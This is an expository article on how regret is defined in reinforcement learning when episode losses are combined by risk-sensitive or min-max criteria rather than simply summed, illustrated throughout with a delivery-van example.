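# Risk-sensitive and min-max performance criteria in reinforcement learning: how regret is defined when episode losses are not simply summed

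## Regret when losses add up

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, makes a series of decisions in an environment that responds partly at random, and improves by observing the resulting losses. Regret, a standard measure of how well it learns, is the learner's loss minus the loss of the best fixed rule of behaviour in hindsight. The textbook version adds up losses over the steps of each run, then over all the runs. Some designers have other goals, such as protection against the worst of several kinds of loss, or against rare but very bad runs. But theorists proved most results about regret for the additive version, and combining losses differently can break those proofs, usually at an identifiable step.

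### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) has states, actions, transition probabilities and losses. The transition probability P(x′|x,a) is the chance that action a in state x leads to state x′. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action. *Online Convex Optimization in Adversarial Markov Decision Processes* (Rosenberg and Mansour, 2019) uses a finite, episodic version. An episode is one run of L steps from a fixed start, after which the environment resets. The states form layers, and each step moves from one layer to the next, so no state occurs twice in an episode.

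Take a delivery van on a trip of two steps. At the depot it can take the highway or the side streets. The highway leads to a clear road with probability 3/4 and to a jam with probability 1/4, while the side streets always lead to a clear road. In either place the van can then stay on its route or turn off, and the trip ends. The loss function ℓ(x,a) gives the price of each action in each state:

- at the depot, 0.1 for the highway and 0.4 for the side streets
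- on the clear road, 0.2 for staying and 0.5 for turning off
- in the jam, 0.9 for staying and 0.5 for turning off

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The policy "highway, then stay whatever happens" has an expected episode total of 0.1 + 3/4 × 0.2 + 1/4 × 0.9 = 0.475. Turning off only in the jam reduces this to 0.375, the lowest any policy can achieve with these losses.

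The occupancy measure q of a policy lists how likely each combination of state, action and next state is during an episode. For "highway, then stay" it puts 3/4 on going from the depot by highway to the clear road, 1/4 on going from the depot by highway to the jam, 3/4 on staying on the clear road and 1/4 on staying in the jam. Everything else gets zero. The entries for each step sum to one, and the probability of entering a state equals the probability of leaving it. One can also go backwards and read the policy off its occupancy measure: divide the probability of being in a state and taking an action there by the probability of being in that state. (Where the policy never visits the state, any choice will do.)

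In an adversarial MDP, the transition probabilities stay fixed, but the loss function may change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. "Adversarial" means only that a guarantee must hold for every sequence of loss functions. The learner picks a policy π_t for episode t before seeing that episode's loss function ℓ_t. Afterwards it sees either all of ℓ_t (full information) or only the losses of the actions it took in the states it visited (bandit feedback).

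### Standard regret, total and average

Write V_t(π) for the expected episode total of policy π under the losses of episode t. The total regret over T episodes is

R_T = Σ_t V_t(π_t) − min_π Σ_t V_t(π).

The comparator is the policy that attains the minimum. It is chosen with knowledge of all the losses, but it must stay the same for the whole run. Suppose the loss for using the highway is 0.9 instead of 0.1 in every even-numbered episode. Taking the highway and turning off in a jam now gives a loss of 0.375 in odd episodes and 1.175 in even ones, an average of 0.775. The side streets always give a loss of 0.6, so they are the comparator's route. A learner that always copies the best policy from the previous episode picks the worse route each time. It averages 0.8875, a regret of 0.2875 per episode however long it runs. A learner that predicted the alternation would average 0.4875 and have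 negative regret. Low regret therefore means that a learner does about as well as the best fixed policy, which may be well short of the best possible performance.

Total regret over T episodes is R_T, and average regret is R_T/T. If total regret grows in proportion to T, as it does for the copying learner, the average stays constant. Regret is sublinear when the total grows more slowly than T, so that the average tends to zero. If the total is exactly √T, the average is 1/√T, and halving it takes four times as many episodes. In that case, total regret is 100 after 10,000 episodes, for an average of 0.01, and 1,000 after a million episodes, for an average of 0.001.

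Regret of order √T counts as success because no learner can do better in the worst case. An estimate from t observations is typically off by about 1/√t, and errors of that size add up to about 2√T over T episodes. In *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions*, Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi (2026) show that not knowing where actions lead is enough to cause regret of this order. When the transitions are unknown, there are MDPs in which every learner has total regret of order at least L√(|X||A|T), where |X| is the number of states and |A| is the number of actions, even though the losses never change and the learner sees all of them.

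Regret can grow more slowly when losses are random rather than arbitrary. In *Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs*, Ito, Jamieson and colleagues (2025) study a learner that knows the transitions but sees only each episode's total loss. If each episode's losses are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, their algorithm has total regret of order log T, compared with √T for arbitrary losses, and they show that neither rate can be improved. Li and colleagues get regret of order a power of log T for random losses even when the transitions are unknown. This is consistent with their own lower bound, even though losses that never change are a special case of random ones, because the logarithmic bound is divided by the gap between the best action and the next best. That gap is constant for a fixed MDP with a clear best action, but it can shrink as T grows in the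 hard cases used to prove the lower bound.

### Linearity in the occupancy measure

Because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, the expected episode total is

V_t(π) = Σ q(x,a,x′) ℓ_t(x,a,x′), or ⟨q, ℓ_t⟩ for short,

where the sum runs over all combinations of state, action and next state. It is linear in q. It is *not* linear in the policy itself, and the van shows why. Let it take the highway with probability p, turn off in a jam with probability r, and always stay on a clear road. With the original losses the expected total is 0.6 − 0.125p − 0.1pr, and the product pr makes this awkward to minimise by standard methods. Now let u = pr/4, the probability that the van ends up in the jam and turns off, which is an entry of the occupancy measure. The same total becomes 0.6 − 0.125p − 0.4u, and the product is gone.

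The occupancy measures of a given MDP form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two occupancy measures is also an occupancy measure. Each episode's loss is therefore a linear function on a convex set, and online optimisation has well-understood algorithms for this problem. Linearity also simplifies the comparator. Since Σ_t ⟨q, ℓ_t⟩ = ⟨q, Σ_t ℓ_t⟩, the best fixed policy for any sequence of losses is the best policy for their average. In the alternating example, the highway's average loss is 0.5, and 0.5 + 0.275 gives the same 0.775 as before.

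### The Bellman recursion

Trying every policy is hopeless in all but tiny problems. Dynamic programming avoids this by working from the last step to the first. Shimkin (2011), in *Dynamic Programming*, lists an "additive cost structure" among the conditions for the method and states it for rewards; with the sign changed, the recursion is

V(x) = min_a { ℓ(x,a) + Σ_x′ P(x′|x,a) V(x′) },

with V equal to zero once the episode is over. V(x) is the smallest expected loss from state x to the end.

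For the van in an odd episode, the last step gives V(clear) = 0.2 by staying and V(jam) = 0.5 by turning off. From the depot, the expected loss is 0.1 + 3/4 × 0.2 + 1/4 × 0.5 = 0.375 on the highway and 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 on the side streets, so the highway is better. This takes three minimisations instead of comparing eight deterministic policies. With ten steps, a hundred states at each step and four actions, it would take 1,000 minimisations, while the number of deterministic policies has 603 digits.

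Because the losses are added, the current loss is a separate term that later choices cannot change. The rest of the episode enters as a weighted average of V(x′) over the next states, with non-negative weights, so lowering V(x′) in any next state can never raise the total. We can therefore optimise the end of the episode first, without knowing how the van will get there.

### Regret as a sum of local gaps

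Regret is a sum over episodes by definition. Less obviously, each episode's share also splits by step and state. Let Q_t(x,a) be the expected loss of taking action a in state x and then following the learner's policy π_t to the end, let π_c be the comparator and let q_c(x) be the probability that the comparator visits x. Then

R_T = Σ_x q_c(x) Σ_t Σ_a (π_t(a|x) − π_c(a|x)) Q_t(x,a).

This is the performance difference lemma. *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* (Kulkarni, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) bases its method on it. The proof compares the two policies at one state. If both take the same action, their immediate losses cancel, leaving only a difference in what follows. If they act differently, this adds a gap at that state. The proof repeats the comparison at each later step until the episode ends.

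As a check, suppose that in one odd episode the learner uses the side streets and always stays, for an expected total loss of 0.6, while the best policy for that episode has an expected loss of 0.375. At the depot, the learner's action leads to an expected loss of 0.6, while taking the highway and then staying, as the learner would, leads to 0.475. The gap is 0.125. In the jam, staying adds 0.4 more loss than turning off, and the comparator gets into the jam a quarter of the time, so this gap contributes 0.1. The two contributions sum to 0.225, which is the difference between the two policies' expected losses. The learner's choice in the jam adds to its regret even though it never enters the jam, because each gap is weighted by how often the comparator reaches that state. This is one reason why learners need to explore.

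For each state, the inner sum is the regret in a much simpler problem, choosing repeatedly among |A| actions, so the algorithm designer can run a simple learning rule at every state and add up the guarantees. But small changes to the algorithm can break this split. In *Narrowing the Gap between Adversarial and Stochastic MDPs via Policy Optimization*, Tiapkin, Chzhen and Stoltz (2024) wanted to cap their estimates of future value at the largest total an episode can reach, which is common practice. The lemma no longer holds with the cap, so they left the cap out and accepted an extra factor of L in their bound.

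### Sunk losses

Suppose the van is in the jam, with a loss of c so far. The episode's total loss will be c + 0.9 if it stays and c + 0.5 if it turns off. Turning off is better by 0.4 whether the loss on the highway was 0.1 or 0.9, because c cancels. The learner may use past losses to predict future ones, but the amount already lost never changes which policy is best from now on.

This is why V needs only the state as its argument, without a running total. It is also why standard regret can use a comparator that depends only on the current state, since a policy that also used the episode's history could do no better. This relies on fixed transitions as well as summed losses. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) considers transitions that may change arbitrarily between episodes. A fixed policy then no longer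 has a single occupancy measure, and the best policy may depend on the whole history of the episode even though the losses are still summed.

### The best bounds known

The following bounds are for total regret and omit logarithmic factors. In 2019 Rosenberg and Mansour proved a bound of order L|X|√(|A|T) for unknown transitions and full information. This improved on a 2012 result by a factor of √|A| but was still a factor of √|X| above the lower bound L√(|X||A|T). Tiapkin and colleagues were the first to remove that factor, but their bound of √(L⁶|X||A|T), where |X| counts the states of all layers together, has a much worse dependence on the episode length L.

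The best growth rate now known for this setting is √(L³|X||A|T), which Schlisselberg, Cohen and Mansour proved for expected regret in *Improved Regret via Variance-Aware Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs* (November 2026). This leaves a gap of only a factor of √L between the upper and lower bounds. However, the new bound improves on the 2019 bound only when T is large, because it has another term, of order L³|X|²|A|, that barely depends on T. Ignoring constants, with 10 steps, 1,000 states and 4 actions, that term is 4 billion, and the 2019 bound stays smaller until roughly 49 billion episodes.

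With bandit feedback and unknown transitions, the best known regret bound from 2020 until November 2026 was L|X|√(|A|T). Kulkarni and colleagues then reached L^(5/2)√(|X||A|T), which matches the lower bound except in its dependence on L. Its leading term is smaller than the older bound only when there are more than about L³ states.

The problem is easier when the transitions are known, and the optimal regret rates for this case are nearly all established. With full information the rate is L√T, which a 2013 algorithm by Zimin and Neu attains. With bandit feedback the same algorithm attains √(L|X||A|T), which is also the lower bound. *Closing the Horizon Gap in Policy Optimization for Adversarial MDPs* (2026) attains the same bandit rate with simple updates at each state, provided that L is not much larger than |A|.

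### Where another rule can enter

A designer can replace the sum or plain average over the steps of an episode, over several loss functions, over the chance outcomes of an episode, or over the episodes themselves.

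## Applying a performance criterion to each episode

Rosenberg and Mansour keep the sum over episodes and change how the losses within an episode combine. Each loss function ℓ_t now gives d numbers between 0 and 1 for every step instead of one, so that a designer can record delay and fuel separately, for instance. For a policy π, let v_k be the expected loss at step k, which is a list of d numbers. A performance criterion C turns the L lists v_0, …, v_(L−1) into a single non-negative number. If C_t(π) is that number for policy π under the losses of episode t, the total regret over T episodes is

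R_T = Σ_t C_t(π_t) − min_π Σ_t C_t(π).

The minimum runs over all fixed stationary policies, meaning policies that look only at the current state and may choose at random. Rosenberg and Mansour give three criteria:

- total expected loss, for d = 1: Σ_k v_k
- min-max, for d loss functions: max_i Σ_k v_k[i]
- loss with risk, for d = 1: α(Σ_k v_k)^c + (1 − α) Σ_k (v_k)^c, with α between 0 and 1 and c greater than 1

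With total expected loss, R_T is the standard regret. The risk-sensitive and min-max criteria combine the losses within an episode in a non-additive way, but R_T still sums the resulting values over the T episodes.

Applying the criterion to each episode before summing affects which policy counts as best. Suppose a van serves a northern and a southern district, and the two loss functions are the delays in each. Route 1 delays the north by 1 in odd episodes and the south by 1 in even ones. Route 2 always delays both by 0.6. Under the min-max criterion, route 1 scores 1 in every episode and route 2 scores 0.6, so over ten episodes the totals are 10 and 6, and the comparator is route 2. But route 1 delays each district by only 5 in total, while route 2 delays each by 6. A designer who cares about the worse-off district's total for the whole run would prefer route 1, and needs a criterion on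 the whole history of losses. The example also shows the loss of a convenient property of standard regret, that the best fixed policy is the best policy for the average of the loss functions. Here, the best policy for the average would be route 1.

### Convexly measurable criteria

The standard analysis relies on each episode's loss being linear in the occupancy measure q. Few other criteria are linear, but many are convex, and online optimisation can work with that. Rosenberg and Mansour call a criterion convexly measurable if there is a convex function f such that

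C(expected step losses of π) = f(q; ℓ)

for every policy π and all transition probabilities, where q is the occupancy measure of π. Choosing a policy for episode t then amounts to choosing q_t, and the regret becomes

R_T = Σ_t f(q_t; ℓ_t) − min_q Σ_t f(q; ℓ_t).

This is online convex optimisation on the set of occupancy measures. The learning algorithm uses only f, so a designer can also skip C and write down f directly.

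Their Lemma 3.2 is a recipe for building such criteria. It covers every criterion of the form

C(v_0, …, v_(L−1)) = g( Σ_k h_1(v_k), …, Σ_k h_m(v_k) ),

where each h_j is any function that turns the d losses of a step into one non-negative number, and g is convex. For the min-max criterion, h_i picks out the i-th loss and g takes the maximum. The proof treats h_j(ℓ) as a new loss function. Its expected total over the episode is ⟨q, h_j(ℓ)⟩, which is linear in q. The criterion is then g applied to m linear functions of q, and a convex function of linear functions is convex.

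The proof begins by applying h_j to the actual loss of each step and then taking the expectation. But C is defined on expected losses, so h_j should be applied to those. Suppose a designer wants to count the steps with a loss above 0.8, so h is 1 above that threshold and 0 below it. When the van takes the highway and then stays on its route, its second step has a loss of 0.2 with probability 3/4 and 0.9 with probability 1/4. The expected loss is 0.375, so applying h to it gives a count of 0. Applying h to the actual losses and then taking the expectation gives 1/4. Only the second calculation is linear in q. The first jumps from 0 to 1 as the expected loss passes 0.8, so it is not convex.

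Rosenberg and Mansour write that a criterion of this form "can be modeled as" convexly measurable. The wording matters for their risk criterion, which raises step losses to the power c, because the two orders give different values, though both versions are convex. For total expected loss and the min-max criterion, the order makes no difference because every h_j is linear.

### Where the expectation sits

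In the lemma, h_j ends up inside the expectation but g stays outside, and for the min-max criterion all the non-linearity is in g. For example, in a single episode with two loss functions, policy A might have losses (1, 0) and policy B losses (0, 1). A third policy flips a fair coin at the start of the episode and then follows A or B. Its expected losses are (1/2, 1/2), so its min-max score under Rosenberg and Mansour's definition is 1/2. But every run has a loss of 1 on one of the two functions, so taking the maximum in each run and then averaging gives a score of 1.

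The expected form applies C to the expected losses, and the realised form takes the expected value of C applied to the losses that actually occur. The two forms can rank policies differently. For example, suppose a steady policy with losses (0.7, 0.7) in every run is available alongside the coin flip, and nothing changes between episodes. In the expected form, the coin flip is the best policy available, and a learner that always plays the steady policy has regret 0.2 per episode. In the realised form, the steady policy is best, and a learner that always flips the coin has regret 0.3 per episode. Each learner therefore has zero regret in one form and regret proportional to T in the other.

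For a convex criterion, the expected form never exceeds the realised form, because Jensen's inequality states that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. For the maximum, each loss in a run is at most the largest loss in that run. The expected value of each loss is therefore at most the expected value of the largest loss, and this includes the loss function with the highest expected value. For this criterion, the two forms agree if the same loss function is the largest in every run. They also agree whenever the criterion is linear, which is why standard reinforcement learning doesn't need to distinguish between them.

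Which form is right depends on the purpose. If a van makes the same trip every day for a year, flipping a coin each morning is a good way to share delays fairly between two districts. But it is a poor choice if the two loss functions measure two kinds of damage to the van, because every trip ends in full damage of one kind or the other.

### How the gap shrinks with repeated runs

Cyrus Derman was probably the first to notice this difference, in a 1970 textbook, according to *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2024). Derman gave no examples and did not estimate the size of the difference. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) raised it again. Convex reinforcement learning, also called "concave utility" or "general utility" reinforcement learning,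 covers problems whose objective is a convex function of how often a policy visits each state, such as imitating an expert's pattern of visits or exploring all states evenly. Mutti and colleagues argued that researchers were optimising the expected form while judging their systems on a few runs, or on just one.

They define a score for every number of runs n in between. The score is the expected value of the criterion applied to the visit frequencies averaged over n runs of the same policy. With n = 1 this is the realised form, and as n grows it approaches the expected form. For the coin flip, the min-max score is 1 for one run, 0.75 for two, 0.62 for ten, 0.54 for a hundred and 0.504 for ten thousand. For large n, the gap to 1/2 is about 0.4/√n.

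*Convex Reinforcement Learning in Finite Trials* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2023) proves that this rate holds generally as an upper bound. The paper maximises a concave utility, so the signs are reversed here. If a designer picks the policy that is best in the expected form and then judges it on n runs, it scores worse than the best policy for n runs by at most order F·L·√(|X|/n), up to logarithmic factors. F is the Lipschitz constant of the criterion, which limits how fast the score can change as the visit frequencies change. The proof first bounds the gap between the two forms for any one policy. This gap is at most F times the expected distance between the observed and true visit frequencies, which standard sampling results put at about √(|X|/n). The gap counts twice because the proof compares two policies.

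An upper bound doesn't show that the gap is ever that large. The coin flip shows that the gap can shrink as slowly as 1/√n. For smoother criteria, Santos and colleagues prove a lower bound that shrinks faster, as 1/n. They assume that the criterion is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as much as some fixed parabola. Their lower bound is the strength of that curvature times the variance of the visit frequencies in a single run, divided by 2n.

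One of their examples resembles the coin flip. A run goes to one of two states and stays there forever, and the criterion is the sum of the squared long-run visit frequencies. If each state is equally likely, the expected form gives 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 and a single run gives 1, as before. With n runs, the score is exactly 1/2 + 1/(2n), which equals their lower bound. After a hundred runs the gap is 0.005, compared with 0.04 for the maximum. The gap shrinks more slowly for the maximum because the maximum has a kink where the two losses are equal, which is where the coin flip puts their expected values. Any imbalance between heads and tails therefore raises the maximum in proportion to the size of the imbalance, whereas the sum of squares is flat at that point, so small imbalances hardly affect it.

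Mutti and colleagues suggested in 2022 that the gap fades when a run never ends, so that one very long run could replace many short ones. Santos and colleagues show that this is only partly true. For long-run averages, the gap disappears if, under every stationary policy, each endless run settles into the same pattern of visits. It remains if a run can get trapped in one of several parts of the environment, as in the example with two states. It also generally remains if later losses count for less than earlier ones, because the early steps keep most of the weight and never average out. Episodes of fixed length L don't provide this averaging either, so the gap remains in Rosenberg and Mansour's setting.

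### Why memory can help

With summed losses, basing actions on earlier events in the episode gives no advantage. In the expected form, the same is true for any convexly measurable criterion, because the score depends only on the occupancy measure and every policy with memory has the same occupancy measure as some memoryless policy. The memoryless policy may have to choose at random, as in the coin-flip example, where any deterministic choice between A and B scores 1.

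In the realised form, a policy with memory can do much better than one without. Suppose a jam delays deliveries in either the north or the south by 1, each with probability 1/2. In both cases the van then reaches the same junction and must choose which district to serve last, which adds a delay of 1 there. A policy that remembers the jam can put the second delay on the other district, so each district has a delay of 1 and the realised min-max score is 1 in every run. A memoryless policy delays the same district twice in half of all runs, whatever it does at the junction, so it scores (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 on average. In the expected form both kinds of policy can score 1, because a memoryless van that flips a coin at the junction also has expected delays of (1, 1).

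The sunk-loss argument fails here because past losses no longer cancel. When the criterion is the maximum of two totals, earlier losses determine which total is larger, and so which further losses would raise the maximum.

Mutti and colleagues prove that for a single run, some deterministic, history-dependent policy is always optimal, and that memoryless policies can be suboptimal. Their proof builds a larger MDP in which each state is the entire history so far. The loss is zero at every step until the end of the episode, when it is the criterion's value for that run. This is an ordinary additive problem, so the Bellman recursion applies and some deterministic policy is optimal. That policy depends only on the current state of the larger MDP, which is the full history in the original one.

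The choice of comparator therefore needs more care in the realised form. In the van example, a learner could match the best memoryless policy and still have a regret of 0.5 per episode against the best policy with memory.

When a designer judges a policy on several runs together, the result depends on what one run can know about another. Mutti and colleagues distinguish three cases, and the coin-flip example with two runs illustrates all of them:

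- If the runs take place one after another, the learner can play A and then B. The average losses are (1/2, 1/2) and the score is 1/2.
- If they take place at the same time but can communicate, one can play A while the other plays B, again for a score of 1/2.
- If they take place at the same time without communicating, both must follow the same policy independently. Always playing A scores 1, and flipping a coin scores 0.75, which is the best possible.

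Mutti and colleagues prove that the first two cases reduce to a single run in a larger MDP, so a deterministic policy with memory is enough. Without communication, the best policy may have to be randomized.

Mutti and colleagues also compare the two approaches numerically, in three environments with two or three states and episodes of 5 to 12 steps. In the exploration task, the learner should visit three states equally often in six steps. The policy optimised for one run did so every time. The policy optimised in the expected form chose actions at random in all three states, and some of its runs visited them unevenly. The results were similar for imitating an expert and for a cautious investment task. They kept the environments as simple as possible to stress how general the effect is, but the experiments do not measure how large it is in bigger problems.

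### The cost of planning for a single run

The larger MDP has a state for every possible history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with L. Mutti and colleagues prove that finding the best policy for a single run is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for all problems unless P = NP. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) gives a shorter proof, which also shows that the problem remains hard when the criterion is smooth and convex.

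The subset-sum problem asks whether some of a given list of whole numbers add up to a given target. It can be written as an MDP in which each state offers one number to include or leave out, and the criterion is the squared difference between the final sum and the target. A score of zero is possible exactly when some subset adds up to the target. With the numbers 3, 5 and 9 and a target of 7, no subset does. The best choice is to include 3 and 5, for a sum of 8 and a score of 1.

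The same problem is trivial in the expected form, because a policy can include a fraction of a number on average. If it always includes 5 and includes 3 with probability 2/3, the expected sum is 7 and the score is a perfect zero. But the actual sum is 8 in two thirds of runs and 5 in the rest, so the average squared difference from 7 is 2, twice what it would be if the policy always included both numbers.

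Learning is less of an obstacle than computation, because sublinear regret is possible in principle for realised criteria if the learner has an oracle that solves the planning problem. Mutti and colleagues assume such an oracle and a learner that does not know the transitions. If the criterion is known and fixed, the total regret over T episodes, measured in the realised form against the best policy with memory, is at most of order L²|X|√(|A|T). That is only a factor of L more than Rosenberg and Mansour's bound for total expected loss, but their bound also allows the losses to change arbitrarily between episodes.

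Santos and colleagues try to approximate it. They replace the history with a running occupancy, a record of how much each state and action has counted so far, with later steps counting for less. They prove that a policy needs no other memory. The running occupancy is easy to update after every step, but it doesn't shrink the larger MDP, because each history has a different one. Their method plans only for the run in progress. Before each action, it simulates many possible continuations with Monte Carlo tree search and takes the action that looks best. The choice becomes optimal with enough simulations.

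One of their test tasks uses Rosenberg and Mansour's min-max criterion with three loss functions, in a small environment where 10% of actions fail and send the learner to a random state. Judged on single runs, a random policy scored 1.23, the policy optimal in the expected form scored 1.17, and tree search scored 1.07. The policy from the expected form achieved well under half of tree search's improvement over the random policy. Tree search did better in eight of the nine combinations of task and environment and tied in the other. However, it needs a simulator of the environment and used 4,000 search iterations per action.

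Santos and colleagues also assume that the planner knows the criterion during the run. In an adversarial MDP, the learner sees ℓ_t only after episode t ends, so it could not plan this way even with unlimited computing power. *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2026) later uses the same running-occupancy construction for risk-sensitive learners.

### When the expected form is good enough

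The main argument for the expected form is that it keeps the problem convex. Mutti and colleagues themselves describe it as largely tractable, with regret only slightly worse than in standard reinforcement learning. Researchers continue to extend it. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), for example, covers concave utilities of the occupancy measure when the transitions are unknown but have a bilinear structure.

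Running a system many times shrinks the gap only if losses are averaged across episodes before the criterion is applied. Rosenberg and Mansour's regret applies the criterion to each episode separately, and the expectation inside it is over imagined repetitions of that one episode under the same losses. A learner that flips the coin for a million episodes has an average score of 1/2 by their definition, but the average of the maximum losses it actually incurs is 1, and running more episodes does not close that gap.

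More runs within each episode do. Suppose that a hundred vans follow the same policy on the same day, and that the designer applies the criterion to their average losses. The coin flip then scores 0.54, close to the 0.5 of the expected form. (This assumes that each van flips its own coin. If all of them follow a single flip, the score is still 1.)

In such cases a regret bound in the expected form also gives a bound in the realised form. Let ε be the largest gap between the two forms for any policy the learner uses, with n runs per episode. Switching from expected to realised scores raises the learner's score by at most ε per episode. By Jensen's inequality, the switch cannot lower the comparator's score, even if the comparator has memory. Average regret in the realised form is therefore at most average regret in the expected form plus ε. This ε is about 0.04 for the hundred vans but 0.5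 for a single van, which is too large for the bound to be of much use.

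## The worst case over several loss functions

The min-max criterion scores a policy by the largest of its d expected episode totals. The d loss functions may record different things, or the same thing for different groups of people. Research on fairness usually concerns the second case and uses rewards, with the goal of maximizing the smallest expected total. If each reward is one minus the loss, this max-min goal is equivalent to the min-max criterion. Most of this research takes the expectation of each total before taking the maximum, as Rosenberg and Mansour do.

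### Sums, weights and mixtures

Suppose there are two loss functions and two policies, A and B, with these expected episode totals:

| Policy | First loss | Second loss | Sum | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| A with probability 5/11, otherwise B | 0.418 | 0.418 | 0.836 | 0.418 |

Minimizing the sum of the two losses selects B, whose worst total is 0.6. If the learner plays A with probability p and B otherwise, its expected totals are 0.1 + 0.7p and 0.6 − 0.4p. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at p = 5/11, where both are about 0.418. This mixture has a better worst case than B, but its two totals add up to about 0.136 more.

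Unequal weights don't single out the mixture either. With weight w on the first loss and 1 − w on the second, A scores 0.2 + 0.6w and B scores 0.6 − 0.5w. A has the lower score when w is below 4/11, and B when it is above. At w = 4/11, both score about 0.418, and so does every mixture of the two. The weights 4/11 and 7/11 therefore give the min-max value but don't identify the min-max policy, because the best mixture ties with A alone, whose worst total is 0.8.

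The two values agree because of the minimax theorem. A weighted average of the totals is never more than the largest total, so for any weights, the lowest weighted score is a lower bound on the min-max value. Equal weights give a bound of 0.35. The theorem implies that the highest such bound equals the min-max value. It applies here because the weighted loss is linear in the occupancy measure and in the weights, and both come from convex sets.

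### A game against a weight player

We can therefore treat the problem as a game. The learner chooses a policy to minimize the weighted loss, and an opponent, the weight player, chooses the weights to maximize it. For any fixed weights, the learner has an ordinary additive problem, which standard methods solve.

*Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) uses regret to show that repeated play finds a near-optimal mixture of policies. If the learner answers each round's weights with the best policy for them, its weighted loss never exceeds the min-max value v. The weight player's best fixed choice in hindsight is to put all the weight on the loss function with the largest average total. If the weight player's average regret is ε, that total is at most ε above the learner's average weighted loss, and so at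 most v + ε. The worst-case loss of the learner's average play is therefore within ε of the best possible.

In a simpler version, called fictitious play, each player responds to the other's average play so far. Suppose the learner starts with equal weights, and after each round the weight player puts all its weight on the loss function with the larger running total. Over the first eleven rounds, the learner plays B, A, B, A, B, B, A, A, B, A, B. That is five A's and six B's, and each loss averages exactly 4.6/11, or about 0.418. Later averages move away from this value and back by smaller and smaller amounts.

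However, playing this sequence in eleven real episodes would give high regret under Rosenberg and Mansour's definition, which takes the maximum in each episode. The learner would score 0.8 five times and 0.6 six times, an average of 0.691, which is worse than always playing B. To score 0.418, it has to average the occupancy measures of A and B and play the corresponding randomised policy in every episode. Without this step, the game controls only a weaker criterion, the maximum of the totals over all episodes.

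*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation* (2026) uses a game of this kind in warehouses and warns of the same problem, since single policies drawn from the mixture may break limits that the mixture respects on average. Eaton and colleagues suggest penalising each policy for the amount by which it exceeds a limit, with no credit for staying below it, so that one policy's slack cannot cancel another's excess.

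### Why one Bellman recursion is not enough

Suppose a van reaches one of two junctions, each with probability 1/2. At the first it can choose between losses of (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6), and at the second between (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6). A recursion that minimises the larger loss at each junction chooses (0.6, 0.6) at both, for a score of 0.6. But choosing (1, 0) at the first and (0, 1) at the second gives expected totals of (0.5, 0.5), for a score of 0.5. The best choice at one junction depends on what the van would do at the other, even though it never visits both in the same episode, and the Bellman recursion cannot account for this.

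For fixed weights the recursion works again:

V_w(x) = min_a { Σ_i w_i ℓ_i(x,a) + Σ_x′ P(x′|x,a) V_w(x′) }.

*The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) builds its method on this. The paper uses discounted rewards over an infinite horizon, but the idea also applies to losses. The value at the start is then a concave, piecewise-linear function of the weights, so hill climbing can find its maximum. For A and B, this function is the smaller of 0.2 + 0.6w and 0.6 − 0.5w, which is largest at w = 4/11.

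At the peak, the recursion still leaves a tie between A and B. Park and colleagues break such ties by adding a small bonus for randomness, equal to α times the entropy of the policy's choices. Each set of weights then has exactly one best policy. If A and B are two actions in a single state and α = 0.1, the best weight on the first loss moves from 0.364 to 0.380, and the best policy for that weight plays A with probability exactly 5/11. In general, the bonus shifts the policy slightly away from the min-max solution, and the shift disappears as α tends to zero.

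When the transitions are known, a single linear program can replace the search. It minimizes v over occupancy measures q and numbers v, subject to ⟨q, ℓ_i⟩ ≤ v for each of the d loss functions ℓ_i. The weights are the dual variables of these constraints.

### Other criteria called "worst case"

A robust MDP has one loss function, and the worst case is taken over transition probabilities. The designer specifies an uncertainty set around the transitions seen in training, and a policy's score V_rob(π) is its highest expected total loss under any transitions in the set. Suppose the delivery van's highway leads to a jam with probability 1/4 in training, and the set allows up to 1/2. Taking the highway and turning off in a jam then scores 0.1 + 1/2 × 0.2 + 1/2 × 0.5 = 0.45, instead of 0.375.

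Robust MDPs have a Bellman recursion if the set is rectangular, meaning that the worst transitions for each state and action can be chosen independently of the others. The recursion then uses the largest expected future loss over the set. The min-max criterion lacks this independence because the same loss function must apply at both junctions. If an opponent could pick a new loss function at each junction, the recursion's answer of 0.6 would be correct.

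Matthias Heger's 1994 minimax criterion takes the worst case over trajectories, so a policy's score is the largest total that can occur with positive probability. For the van, taking the highway and turning off if there is a jam can lead to a total of 0.6, the same as taking the side streets and then the clear road. The two routes tie, although the highway's expected total is much lower, and they would still tie if jams happened once in a million trips. This criterion also has a recursion, which uses the worst possible next state instead of the average over next states.

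The statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 to minimise the largest regret, where regret under each loss function is the total loss minus the lowest total possible under that function. If A, B and their mixtures are the only options, A has regrets of (0.7, 0) and B has regrets of (0, 0.4). Playing A with probability 4/11 brings both regrets to 0.255. The expected losses are then 0.355 and 0.455, so the worst loss is higher than the 0.418 of the min-max mixture. Savage's rule has a different comparator for each loss function, while regret under the min-max criterion has one comparator, the policy with the best min-max score. Theorists who call a regret bound "minimax optimal" mean something close to Savage's sense, that no learner can guarantee lower regret across all environments.

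### Regret in robust MDPs

In online robust reinforcement learning, the learner collects data only in the training environment, but its score assumes the worst transitions in the set. Total regret over T episodes is

R_T = Σ_t [ V_rob(π_t) − min_π V_rob(π) ].

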